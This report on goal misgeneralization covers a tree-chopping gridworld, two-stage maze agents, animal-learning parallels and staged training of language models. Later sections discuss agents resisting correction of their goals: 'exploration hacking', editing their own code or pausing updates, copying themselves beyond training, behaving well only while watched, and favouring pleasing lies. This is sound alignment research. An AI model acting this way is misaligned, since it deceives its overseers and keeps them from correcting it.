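The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that starts with 10 trees, and gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. If there are fewer than 10 trees, a new one may grow on a random empty square. The chance of this on any given step is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

where n is the number of trees standing, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. The formula gives these values:

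| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 2 | 0.137 | 7.3 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

In the long run the agent can't chop more trees than grow, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. The last tree matters most because new trees still grow at almost a third of the top rate with one tree standing, but chopping that tree cuts the rate by a factor of nearly 90,000.

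The grid never resets, and there is no separate test. Shah and colleagues ran 256 instances of the grid and tracked the number of trees and the policy's "affinity" for them, which is roughly how strongly the policy favored chopping. They show one training run and report that other random seeds gave similar results.

At first the agent was bad at chopping, so trees remained plentiful. With practice it chopped faster and earned more reward. It then chopped trees faster than they could grow back, and each lost tree slowed regrowth further. The last trees can disappear quickly. If only one tree is left and it is six steps away, there is a 58 percent chance that no other tree will grow before the agent gets there.

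Reward then stayed very low for a long time. A bare grid gets a new tree after a million steps on average, so across 256 bare grids a tree would appear about every 3,900 steps. As trees came back, the agent kept learning and eventually chopped them sustainably.

### Why this counts as goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data, so whatever it encounters next is a test. Their forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* credits Evan Hubinger with the general argument that, for this reason, continual learning makes little difference. An agent always acts on what it has learned so far, and its next action may do harm before the next update.

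Trees were always plentiful in the agent's early experience, so "chop trees as fast as possible" and "chop trees sustainably" required much the same behavior. The agent learned the first goal. When trees became scarce, the two goals required different behavior, but the agent kept chopping as skillfully as before.

The agent's own skill caused the distribution shift here, whereas in CoinRun researchers caused it by moving the coin. A beginner can't clear a grid, so early training didn't include the nearly bare grids that would have distinguished the two goals.

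In another of the paper's examples, the agent also causes the shift itself. It collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters on contact. Shields are very important in short training episodes. In longer episodes, the agent eventually destroys all the monsters and should then collect only apples, but it keeps collecting shields.

The tree-chopping agent may have wanted the largest possible harvest over its lifetime and cleared the grid only because it didn't know that new trees depend on standing ones. The experiment can't rule this out, and the distinction between a wrong goal and a false belief may not mean much for a network with no separate world model. It matters for a brain-like agent, because learning how trees regrow could correct a false belief but not a preference for fast chopping.

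### How much can one small grid show?

The tree gridworld is a single toy environment. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed such examples to fail in this way, so the examples are little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. According to their post, they first planned a never-ending version of the monster game, but couldn't find an algorithm that learned even to collect shields. They removed the shields, adjusted some settings, and got the result fairly quickly.

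A commenter on *More examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests that systems can misgeneralize competently in unusual circumstances but don't in most situations. The person replying accepts this for the systems of the time, but not for future systems that are more general and capable.

There is also little independent confirmation. The team released no code for the grid. A participant in an AI alignment course rebuilt it from the paper's description and got a PPO agent to start learning in it, but had not yet tried to reproduce the collapse and recovery (*Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*, 2024).

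One example is enough to refute the claim that an agent can't misgeneralize its goal as long as it keeps learning. The mechanism is easy to check, since anyone can work out from the formula what fast chopping does to the trees. The experiment doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure or how often agents recover.

Recovery is not guaranteed. In *Jelly Bean World* (2020), another environment without resets, several kinds of learning agent seemed to learn well for the first million steps, then did worse, and eventually got stuck and collected no reward. Further learning didn't help them recover, though the cause may have been a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal.

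### When continued learning corrects a goal

The tree-chopping agent recovered because its wrong goal lowered its reward, it encountered a situation that exposed the mistake, its learning algorithm could attribute the lost reward to the chopping, and the trees could grow back. If any of these conditions fails, continued learning may leave the wrong goal in place.

The drop in reward was unmistakable once the trees were gone, but milder overharvesting would have been harder to detect. An agent that keeps five trees standing can harvest about 22 trees per 100 steps, compared with 29 for one that keeps nine. If the designers also cared about birds that nest in the trees but rewarded only chopping, losing the birds would not lower the agent's reward, so the agent would learn nothing from the loss.

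Pursuing its wrong goal was bound to lead the agent to the situation that exposed the error. Not every wrong goal does this; a CoinRun agent that steers around coins, for example, rarely learns how much reward they give. Some agents also avoid corrective experience on purpose.

Tracing the loss to its cause is harder than it looks, because chopping the last tree pays 1 immediately and the cost comes later. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has seen only well-stocked grids, so its value function gives every state a value of 8, including a bare grid. When it chops the last tree, the prediction error is

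1 + 0.99 × 8 − 8 = 0.92

This error is positive, so the agent treats its worst possible move as better than expected. Each step on the bare grid then produces a small error of about −0.08. With a learning rate of 0.5, the bare grid's value falls by half a percent per step and takes about 460 steps to fall from 8 to 0.8. After that, chopping a last tree would produce a much larger error of about −6.2, but there is no tree left to chop. The agent has to wait for the trees to return before it can learn to leave the last one standing. Algorithms that add up rewards over many steps can learn this sooner, and so can an agent with other grids where trees remain.

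The trees grew back because the designers had set the minimum growth chance to one in a million. If they had set it to zero, the agent might still have learned that a bare grid is worthless, but it would have had no chance to act on that lesson.

*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when it is safe to rely on retraining. Compare a system that keeps retraining on new data with one that has the right goal from the start. Given a good training objective, Christiano argues, the total loss should be at most some constant times

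ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that any one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from them, and T is the total number of decisions. If T grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the bound grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for a simple class of learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

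The bound is useful only if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. In a grid where trees can't return, chopping the last one gives the agent one tree but could deprive it of about 87,000 over the next million steps. Christiano's low-stakes case also excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a similar situation, in which an agent copies itself to a server where it can't be trained further.

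Trial and error needs outside help when some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell which is which, and trying one to find out may leave it with low reward permanently.

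Their solution is a mentor who shows the agent what to do when it asks. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proves that in general an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor. The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. In the tree grid, the agent would have to compare the current number of trees with the numbers in situations its mentor had already covered. It would miss the danger if it only compared each step with the one before, because the trees disappear one at a time.

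Even a successful correction may apply only to the situations that produced it, and an older goal can survive elsewhere.

### An agent that could see the collapse coming

A brain-like agent might avoid the collapse altogether by imagining chopping at full speed, predicting a bare grid, and rejecting the plan. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* notes that foresight and planning don't require updates to an agent's desires. The agent would only need an accurate world model and a value function that already rated a bare grid as bad.

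The first difficulty is that the agent's world model can be wrong about a bare grid, because the agent sees little evidence of the danger while trees are plentiful. If it learned the growth rates with nine and five trees standing and extrapolated in a straight line, it would expect a new tree on 14 percent of steps in a bare grid, when the true figure is one in a million. Its plan to clear the grid would then look reasonable. An agent that knew trees grow from the seeds of other trees would do better, but it would have to get that knowledge from a source other than its own chopping.

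An agent that predicts the collapse correctly may still cause it. Suppose one tree is left, right beside the agent. The agent can chop it now for a reward of 1, or always leave one tree standing and chop only the new ones. Ignoring walking time, the second plan is worth about

0.087 × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 this comes to 8.6, so the agent should leave the tree. With γ at 0.9 it comes to only 0.78, so the agent should chop it. The two plans are equally good when γ is about 0.92. An agent that discounts later rewards more steeply would clear the grid knowingly, and no amount of further learning would change its mind, because by its own standard it has made no mistake.

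Foresight also helps less if the agent has come to value chopping for its own sake, as happened with the surplus keys. To hold back, it then has to dislike the bare grid more than it likes chopping all the trees on the way there.

People are the only complete example of a brain-like agent, and they do poorly at this kind of task. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. Most knew the industry, and none had competitors to make them rush, but on average they still built up 60 percent too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level, though this is far from extinction.

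In another experiment by Erling Moxnes, participants set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier herds had badly overgrazed the lichen. Every participant allowed too much grazing. *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* attributes this mainly to static mental models: people didn't properly account for how the lichen's growth changes over time. *Challenges for sustainability* (Moxnes, 2023) also blames a habit of waiting to see what happens, which leads people to overinvest and deplete the resource. Relying on value updates to correct a goal is a similar wait-and-see strategy.

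Better information about regrowth seems to help. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* repeated a later lichen experiment by Moxnes, but first gave participants an interactive program that showed how the lichen's growth rate varies. The results suggest that this reduced misunderstandings from the first trial, before participants had depleted anything. A brain-like agent could practice in its own world model in the same way, but only if that model already contained the right rule for regrowth.

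## Mazes with two training stages: goals that outlast later training

The tree-chopping agent had one reward function throughout. Designers who notice that an agent has learned the wrong goal may instead train it further on a better one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young studied what remains of the first goal after this further training. They rewarded agents for reaching one object, then for reaching another. The agents kept valuing features of the first object even when the second stage never rewarded those features.

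### Twelve objects and 276 choices

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid with one goal object. The object is black, red or blue, and its shape is a cross, a diamond, a plus sign or a ring, which makes 12 possible goals. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step gives a reward of -0.1. The walls change between episodes, but the goal object stays the same throughout each training stage. The agent is a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters that learns by PPO for 3 million steps per stage.

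Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a red or black object as its second goal. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each use one color channel, so their results should mirror each other. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 had one training stage and 96 had two. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

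Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, with one new color and two new shapes among them, which made 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

The 108 agents in the main analysis had never had to choose between objects, so their choices could easily have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young scored each object separately for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. In this system, the probability that an agent picks one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any set of scores. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly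 predicted the preferred object for 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, averaged over all 298 agents, compared with about half for guessing.

So each agent had a nearly consistent ranking of objects, most of which it had never seen. Whether a choice is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, as with the yellow gem and the red line.

### Shape against color

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature gives a rough measure of how much the agent values that feature. By this measure, shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had reported. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls are also black.

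On average the agents preferred shape to color, but there were exceptions. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young connect the general pattern to earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape, but the exceptions suggest that the preference also depends on the particular color and shape, and on how easily the network can tell them from the background.

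### What survived the second stage

One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences.

To test whether this was typical, Brown and Young compared agents whose training histories differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued that feature much more at the end of training if their first goal had included it than if the first goal had something else in its place. This held whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

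When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it learned to value the new one. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Order therefore mattered for such pairs, and agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. The researchers found no strong effect of order for goals with nothing in common.

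Most agents ignored most objects, but agents trained on more features pursued more objects. Retraining an agent on a new goal thus tended to widen the range of objects it pursued.

A designer watching the reward would have seen little of this. Reward often fell when the goal changed but recovered quickly. In some cases reward never fell, because the agent already valued a feature of the new goal and went straight to it.

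### A model in which training stops when the goal is good enough

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. The model describes an agent by how much the agent values each feature, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Each training stage changes the feature values only until the new goal's value reaches a target.

If all features are equally easy to learn, the two features of the goal share whatever is missing:

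change in each feature = (target − current value of the goal) / 2

With a target of 1 and every value starting at 0, the model gives these results:

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond is worth | Red cross is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

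When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Only 0.5 is left to learn, so red and cross gain 0.25 each. The cross ends up with half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on it first. The diamond keeps its 0.5 because no diamond appears in the second stage.

According to the last two columns, the agent should prefer the red diamond to the red cross after the second stage, even though that stage rewarded only the red cross. This is because red gained value in the second stage, and the old goal is also red. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, all four features would have a value of 0.5, and the agent would value its old and new goals equally.

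The actual model doesn't assume that features are equally easy to learn. Its rule is

w becomes w + Sᵀφ × (1/τ − φ · Sw) / |Sᵀφ|²

The vector φ has a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for every other feature. The agent's underlying values are w, and the matrix S converts them into the value of each feature. S captures how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. The goal's current value is φ · Sw, and its target value is 1/τ. Training moves w along the shortest path to a point where the goal has its target value, and each new stage starts where the last one ended.

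The researchers fitted 57 numbers to the behavior of all 298 agents together. The fitted target was about 1.43. In the fitted table, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to crosses as to red, while training on a red diamond adds somewhat more to red than to diamonds. Under the rule, these figures still make the red diamond worth more than the red cross after both stages.

### How much does the order matter?

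Brown and Young compared their model with simpler ones using the average KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities of an agent's choices match the observed frequencies and grows as the two differ more. The right-hand column gives the results for predicting two-stage agents with models fitted only to one-stage agents.

| Model | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
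|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Only the last stage counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Both stages count, in no particular order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Both stages count, in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |

The model that leaves out the first stage does clearly worse, which is good evidence that first-stage values persist. The evidence that order matters is much weaker, because a model that leaves out order does almost as well on the full set of agents and only moderately worse on the harder test.

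Most of the pattern in the worked example comes from the overlap between the goals. If the agent trained on the red diamond and the red cross at the same time, red would end at about 0.67 and the diamond and cross at about 0.33 each. Red would still be the strongest feature, and the cross would still be worth less than the 0.5 it would have had alone. Training order decides only whether the diamond or the cross ends with the higher value, and it makes no difference when the goals don't overlap.

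Another reason for caution is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and results varied widely between seeds in the yellow-line experiments. Averaging over many combinations of goals partly makes up for this, but it doesn't help with individual cases, such as the agent that kept preferring blue diamonds. They also used only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. They note that much longer training might make old values and easily learned features less important.

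The overlap between the two goals has to be part of the reason new features gained so little value in the second stage, because the new feature did much better when the goals had nothing in common. Neural networks can also lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on, but this general loss of plasticity should have held back every new feature, whether or not the goals overlapped.

### Blocking

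The model resembles a theory of animal learning from 1972, and Brown and Young say that it inspired them. *How common is a common error term?* gives the theory, known as the Rescorla-Wagner model, in this form:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in how strongly an animal associates a cue, such as a light, with an outcome, such as food. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The learning rate α depends on the cue, and β depends on the outcome. The coin-and-wall calculations for CoinRun used essentially this rule. In the mazes, λ corresponds to the target and each feature is a cue.

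Because the cues share one prediction error, if one of them already predicts the outcome, the others gain little value. This explains blocking, in which a coin would gain no value if the wall beside it already predicted the full reward. According to *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect*, Leon Kamin, who discovered blocking in animals, proposed that they learn only when something surprises them.

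The red cross is a case of partial blocking. Red already supplied half of the target value, so the cross gained half the value it would have gained alone. Blocking would have been complete if the first stage had given red the full value of 1.

A related effect, overshadowing, occurs when two new cues appear together and most of the learning goes to the more noticeable one. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* explains that the theory accounts for this by multiplying each update by the cue's salience, roughly how much it stands out. Crosses seem to have overshadowed red in the same way.

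The theory also predicts that a reward can lower a cue's value. If an animal learns two cues separately and then meets them together, their combined value predicts more than the usual reward, so both cues lose value when only the usual reward arrives. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* reports that Robert Rescorla found this effect, called overexpectation, in an experiment. The maze model makes a similar prediction. An agent that returned to the red diamond after both stages would value it at 1.25 when the target is 1, so more training on this old goal would lower the values of red and diamond by 0.125 each.

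Researchers still dispute how reliable blocking is in animals. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that their methods may explain the failures, for example how noticeable the cues were or their reliance on a single control procedure. The maze results don't depend on this dispute, because the researchers measured the inhibition directly in their agents. But the dispute is a reason not to assume that an established value will always keep a new one from forming.

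### The second stage wasn't a correction

For the 96 two-stage agents, the second stage rewarded a new object in mazes that didn't contain the old one. An agent could not go to a blue diamond and find that it no longer gave a reward, so it had no evidence against its old goal. The experiment therefore tests whether an old value survives later training in which its object is absent, but not whether it survives an attempt to remove it.

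If the old goal were present in the new mazes but unrewarded, the model predicts that training would lower its value, with a stronger effect the more often the agent chose it. The effect would weaken as the agent learned to choose the new goal instead, so the old goal would become less attractive than the new one but not necessarily worthless.

Extinction experiments on animals come closer to deliberate correction. Researchers stop giving an animal the outcome that a cue or an action used to bring, and the animal gradually stops responding. The psychologist Mark Bouton writes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that extinction weakens a response without erasing the original learning. The animal learns to withhold the response in a particular context, and the response can come back if the context changes, which psychologists call renewal. The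 value-update rule from the start of the report would instead treat extinction as unlearning, since the cue's value falls toward zero.

A context here is whatever stays constant in the background during a session. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes one of Bouton's experiments, in which the contexts differed in their floor bars, wall decoration, smell, and the position of the levers and food cups.

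*SSCC TD*, a paper that simulates such results, describes another experiment by Bouton and a colleague. Rats heard a tone followed by food 40 times in context A. They then underwent extinction, hearing the tone 28 times without food, with some rats in context A and others in context B. The rats that underwent extinction in B responded to the tone again when tested back in A.

### Why an old response returns in one place and not another

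The Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce renewal if the context is a cue that can gain or lose value. Suppose the tone and room A each gain 0.5 in training, so that together they predict a reward of 1. In room B, the tone alone predicts 0.5. When no food comes, the prediction error is split equally between the tone and room B, so the tone falls to 0.25 and room B to −0.25. These values cancel, so the rat expects no food when it hears the tone in room B and stops responding, although the tone has kept half of its value.

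| Learned in | Extinction in | Tested in | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | 0 |
| A | B | A | 0.75 |
| A | B | C, a new room | 0.25 |
| A | A | B | 0 |

The bottom row differs because the tone and room A lose their values together. Nothing has protected the tone's value, so changing rooms does not restore it.

*Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* found much the same pattern in rats that had learned to expect alcohol or sugar. The response reliably returned when the rats went back to the context where they had learned it, but leaving the extinction context was not enough to bring it back reliably. In a third context, it returned in only some rats. When learning and extinction had taken place in the same context, it didn't return in a new one.

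The calculation is too simple to be the whole explanation. Real rats also spend time in room A without food, so the room should lose some of its value. *SSCC TD* notes plenty of evidence that adding up the values of cues and contexts can't explain every case of renewal. Bouton's account, in which the context controls whether the animal withholds its response, doesn't require the room itself to have value.

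Punishment doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that when researchers suppress an action by adding a shock in context B, the action also returns in context A. *Minding the Gap* describes another kind of relapse, called resurgence, which needs no change of place. In resurgence, an old response can increase again when a newer one is no longer rewarded. The same paper notes that animals readily carry what they first learned into new situations, but tend to confine what they learned in extinction to the place where they learned it.

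People show renewal too. In *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, participants stopped predicting stomach trouble from a cue in one context, but one group started predicting it again in a different context.

### Larger models trained in stages

Developers also train language models in several stages, so the same question arises on a larger scale. These models aren't brain-like agents, but results from them can indicate whether goals persist through later training only in small maze networks.

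Several results suggest that it isn't. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents about AI systems behaving well to one model's training text, making up about 1 percent of it, and then gave all the models identical later training. In test scenarios with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, that model chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Early training doesn't always persist so simply. The model given extra documents about AI systems behaving badly also ended up better than the ordinary one, and the researchers suggest that the extra examples may have made the bad behavior easier for later training to target.

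*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models to prefer helpful answers and then harmless ones, or the reverse. In both orders, the second stage weakened the first preference without removing it, but the size of the loss depended on which preference came first. The first preference's reward margin, a measure of how strongly the model favors the preferred answer, fell by 24 percent when that preference was harmlessness and by 69 percent when it was helpfulness.

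Later stages of training can also have little effect on values. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preferences between answers. The first stage generally established the values that the models expressed, and the second rarely changed them. Earlier training may also affect how models respond to later training, even if they seemed alike beforehand. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) matched models on instruction-following, refusals and ability, then gave them the same further training. The models diverged because the last part of their original training had differed.

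The closest parallel to renewal comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated questions too. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of good answers. Bad answers to standard questions almost disappeared, but the rate was about ten times higher when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as code.

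The higher rate was only 0.41 percent, or roughly ten bad answers in 2,400. The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training instead of giving them in sequence. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3 percent of the time with the code instruction and less than 0.4 percent without it. A standard test can therefore miss a good deal of bad behavior that depends on context, but in this experiment a long second stage of good examples removed most of it.

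### A first stage that 164 examples could override

The strongest evidence against lasting early goals comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. In the first stage, one copy of the largest model trained on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) of documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. Another copy trained on documents about clerks who maximize profit. Both then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favored the same crew, so the examples fit either motive, as the CoinRun levels did.

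When the two motives later called for different crews, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the second followed profit 92 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples (2 percent) favoring the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter 13 percent of the time, and the profit model followed profit 46 percent.

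This contradicts the maze results less than it seems to. Each of the 164 examples showed that the old goal was wrong, as did the 2 percent of CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin, but nothing in the second stage of the mazes did. The first stages also differed, because the maze agents had spent 3 million steps earning reward for their first goal, while the clerks had mostly read about theirs. In a brain-like agent, reading would improve the world model but might hardly change the value function.

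Some effects of the first stage survived. In conversation, the charter model kept endorsing the charter about as often as before. Its choices also became more sensitive to price, and it gave up the charter more readily as the charter's crew became more expensive. The rules may still have influenced its choices, but no longer enough to justify a large extra cost. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, models that had read about the charter sometimes quoted it word for word in their reasoning but then chose the cheaper crew.

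The drop from 90 to 13 percent is too large to dismiss, even though Baines and colleagues used one random seed for most conditions and expect AI companies to have better methods than theirs. An early goal can be fragile when later training directly contradicts it, even in a small share of cases.

### Covered values in a brain-like agent

A brain-like agent updates its values in the same basic way as the maze model, so the value of an old concept should stay the same if later training never activates that concept. New experience can then mask the old value without erasing it.

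Suppose designers first reward an agent for pleasing its supervisor and later for telling its supervisor the truth. The two goals share the concept "supervisor". With the numbers from the worked example, "supervisor" ends at 0.75, "pleasing" at 0.5 and "truth" at 0.25. The agent tells the truth throughout the second stage and earns full reward. When it later has to choose between a pleasing lie and an unwelcome truth, it favors the lie, which totals 1.25 (0.75 + 0.5), over the truth, which totals 1 (0.75 + 0.25). The designers could have avoided this by including such choices in the second stage and rewarding only the truth.

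Even then, the agent might learn that the correction applies only in some settings. A brain-like agent can form a concept of "being retrained", and it could associate part of the correction with that concept, as the rats did with room B. The agent would then behave well while its designers were correcting it and less well when it went back to its old work. Spreading the correction over many settings, including the one where the agent learned its first goal, should make this less likely.

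A brain-like agent's ability to plan adds a risk that the maze experiment couldn't reveal. A maze agent that still prefers diamonds after later training goes to a diamond only if one appears on the screen, and a rat returns to its first cage only if someone puts it there. A brain-like agent can remember that diamonds exist, work out where to find them, and plan to go there.

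## Drug avoidance and compassion: human values that are kept from updating

The maze agents kept their first goals by accident, because nothing in their later training counted against those goals. People also keep some learned values even though they never stop learning, and sometimes they do so on purpose. Steven Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he argues that a brain-like agent could protect its desires in the same way. He thinks compassion persists because the brain itself switches off part of its learning.

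### Avoiding a drug in order not to want it

Byrnes calls the first behavior deliberate incomplete exploration. In reinforcement learning, an agent explores by trying new actions and getting into new situations. Its exploration is incomplete if it has never been in certain situations, so its value function has had no chance to learn whether the reward function would rate them highly. The incompleteness is deliberate if the agent avoids a situation because it foresees that the experience would change what it wants.

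Suppose Anna gets a reward of 4 a day from her work and correctly values it at 4. A drug would give her a reward of 10 a day, but she has never taken it and values it at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, one dose would raise that value to 5. She would then prefer the drug to her work, and each further dose would strengthen the preference. Anna can foresee all this. The table compares her two plans over 100 days.

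| Plan | Score by Anna's present values | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never try the drug | 400 | 400 |
| Try it once, then do whatever she wants most | 0 | 1,000 |

Anna judges both plans by the values she has now, so she never tries the drug. Her value function has misgeneralized, because it scores a plan at 0 when that plan would bring a reward of 1,000. A single dose would start to correct the error, but she deliberately avoids taking one. She may even know from other people exactly how pleasant the drug is. That knowledge improves her world model, but it doesn't update her value function the way feeling the pleasure would.

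Real drugs are a less clear example than this one because they also cause illness and withdrawal. A person may avoid them because he or she correctly expects less reward overall. In that case the person's values agree with their innate reward, so nothing has misgeneralized. Avoiding a drug counts as misgeneralization only if taking it would bring more reward overall.

An agent can deliberately leave its exploration incomplete only if it understands itself and its situation and can act with foresight. A Procgen agent can't do this, because it has no built-in model of how training changes it, and once its weights are frozen there are no updates to avoid. The CoinRun agent also ran past a rewarding object, but it wasn't trying to stay indifferent to coins.

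The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar. Byrnes finds that name too negative, because the behavior can be good or bad from the designers' point of view. Avoiding certain experiences protects the agent's current goal, which is good if the designers intended that goal but otherwise prevents them from correcting it.

A software agent could also use more direct methods, such as breaking into its own code to lower its learning rate or building a successor with different rules for updating desires. Byrnes also imagines an agent giving itself a button that pauses each update so it can inspect the change and undo it. People have almost no equivalent, since brain surgery is much harder than editing code.

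### Why long-term plans favor keeping one's values

Byrnes gives the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is partway through a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he would then stop working on disarmament. He can refuse even if he values his current desires only because he needs them to finish the project, just as he needs money and staff.

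This is a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to find the same means useful. It applies mainly to goals about the distant future. A change in what Anna wants is a loss of 4 a day by her present values. If she cares only about the next 10 days, the total loss is 40, and a curiosity worth 50 would be enough to make her try the drug. If she cares about the next 1,000 days, the loss is 4,000, and the same curiosity is not enough.

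Byrnes thinks that a highly capable agent must have some desires about the future, or it would be too ineffective to count as highly capable. He therefore expects such agents to resist changes to their desires by default. But he warns that this argument is not conclusive, because other desires can lead an agent to accept or even seek such a change.

People call some changes to their desires brainwashing, and a young radical may tell friends to shoot him if he ever becomes a conservative. Yet many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and feel older and wiser. Byrnes accepts that they may partly be rationalizing changes they had no choice about, but still thinks the human case shows that agents don't inevitably protect their desires from change, even when they are smart, ambitious and understand themselves. An agent may also want to block an update but be unable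 to.

One commenter on the post doubts that the human case applies to agents far more intelligent than any person. Most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, so their openness to change may just reflect limited effort. The commenter adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to design a stable motivation system without an incentive to protect its goals. That failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but not that it is unsolvable. The point about effort seems stronger because it explains why people could be a misleading example.

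The same commenter argues that some preferences are harder to get around than others. Suppose the quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. Someone who dislikes the smell only while smelling it wouldn't mind wearing a mask that blocks it, but someone who wants never to walk through such a place would object, because they would still be walking through it. An agent with both kinds of preference could gradually find ways around its short-term preferences to satisfy its long-term ones. If its honesty is only a momentary discomfort with lying, for example, it might arrange not to feel the discomfort.

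Byrnes has since presented a related worry as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). The optimist argues that a desire to be honest need not be short-sighted, because an agent that takes pride in its honesty could notice that it is slowly arranging to become less honest, and object to that too. Byrnes concludes that the long-term desires could win but don't have to, and that designers would have to get the balance right.

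### Omega's button

The second human case begins with a thought experiment in which Omega, an all-powerful supernatural being, visits Byrnes every day and offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of a humanlike alien, who is so far away that he and Byrnes could never affect each other. In exchange, Omega permanently protects 100,000 people from HIV. Nobody will ever know. Byrnes says he would press it.

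The offers get worse each day. On the tenth day, pressing the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens, and his spouse would get a small bubble tea in exchange. Again nobody would know, and Byrnes would refuse.

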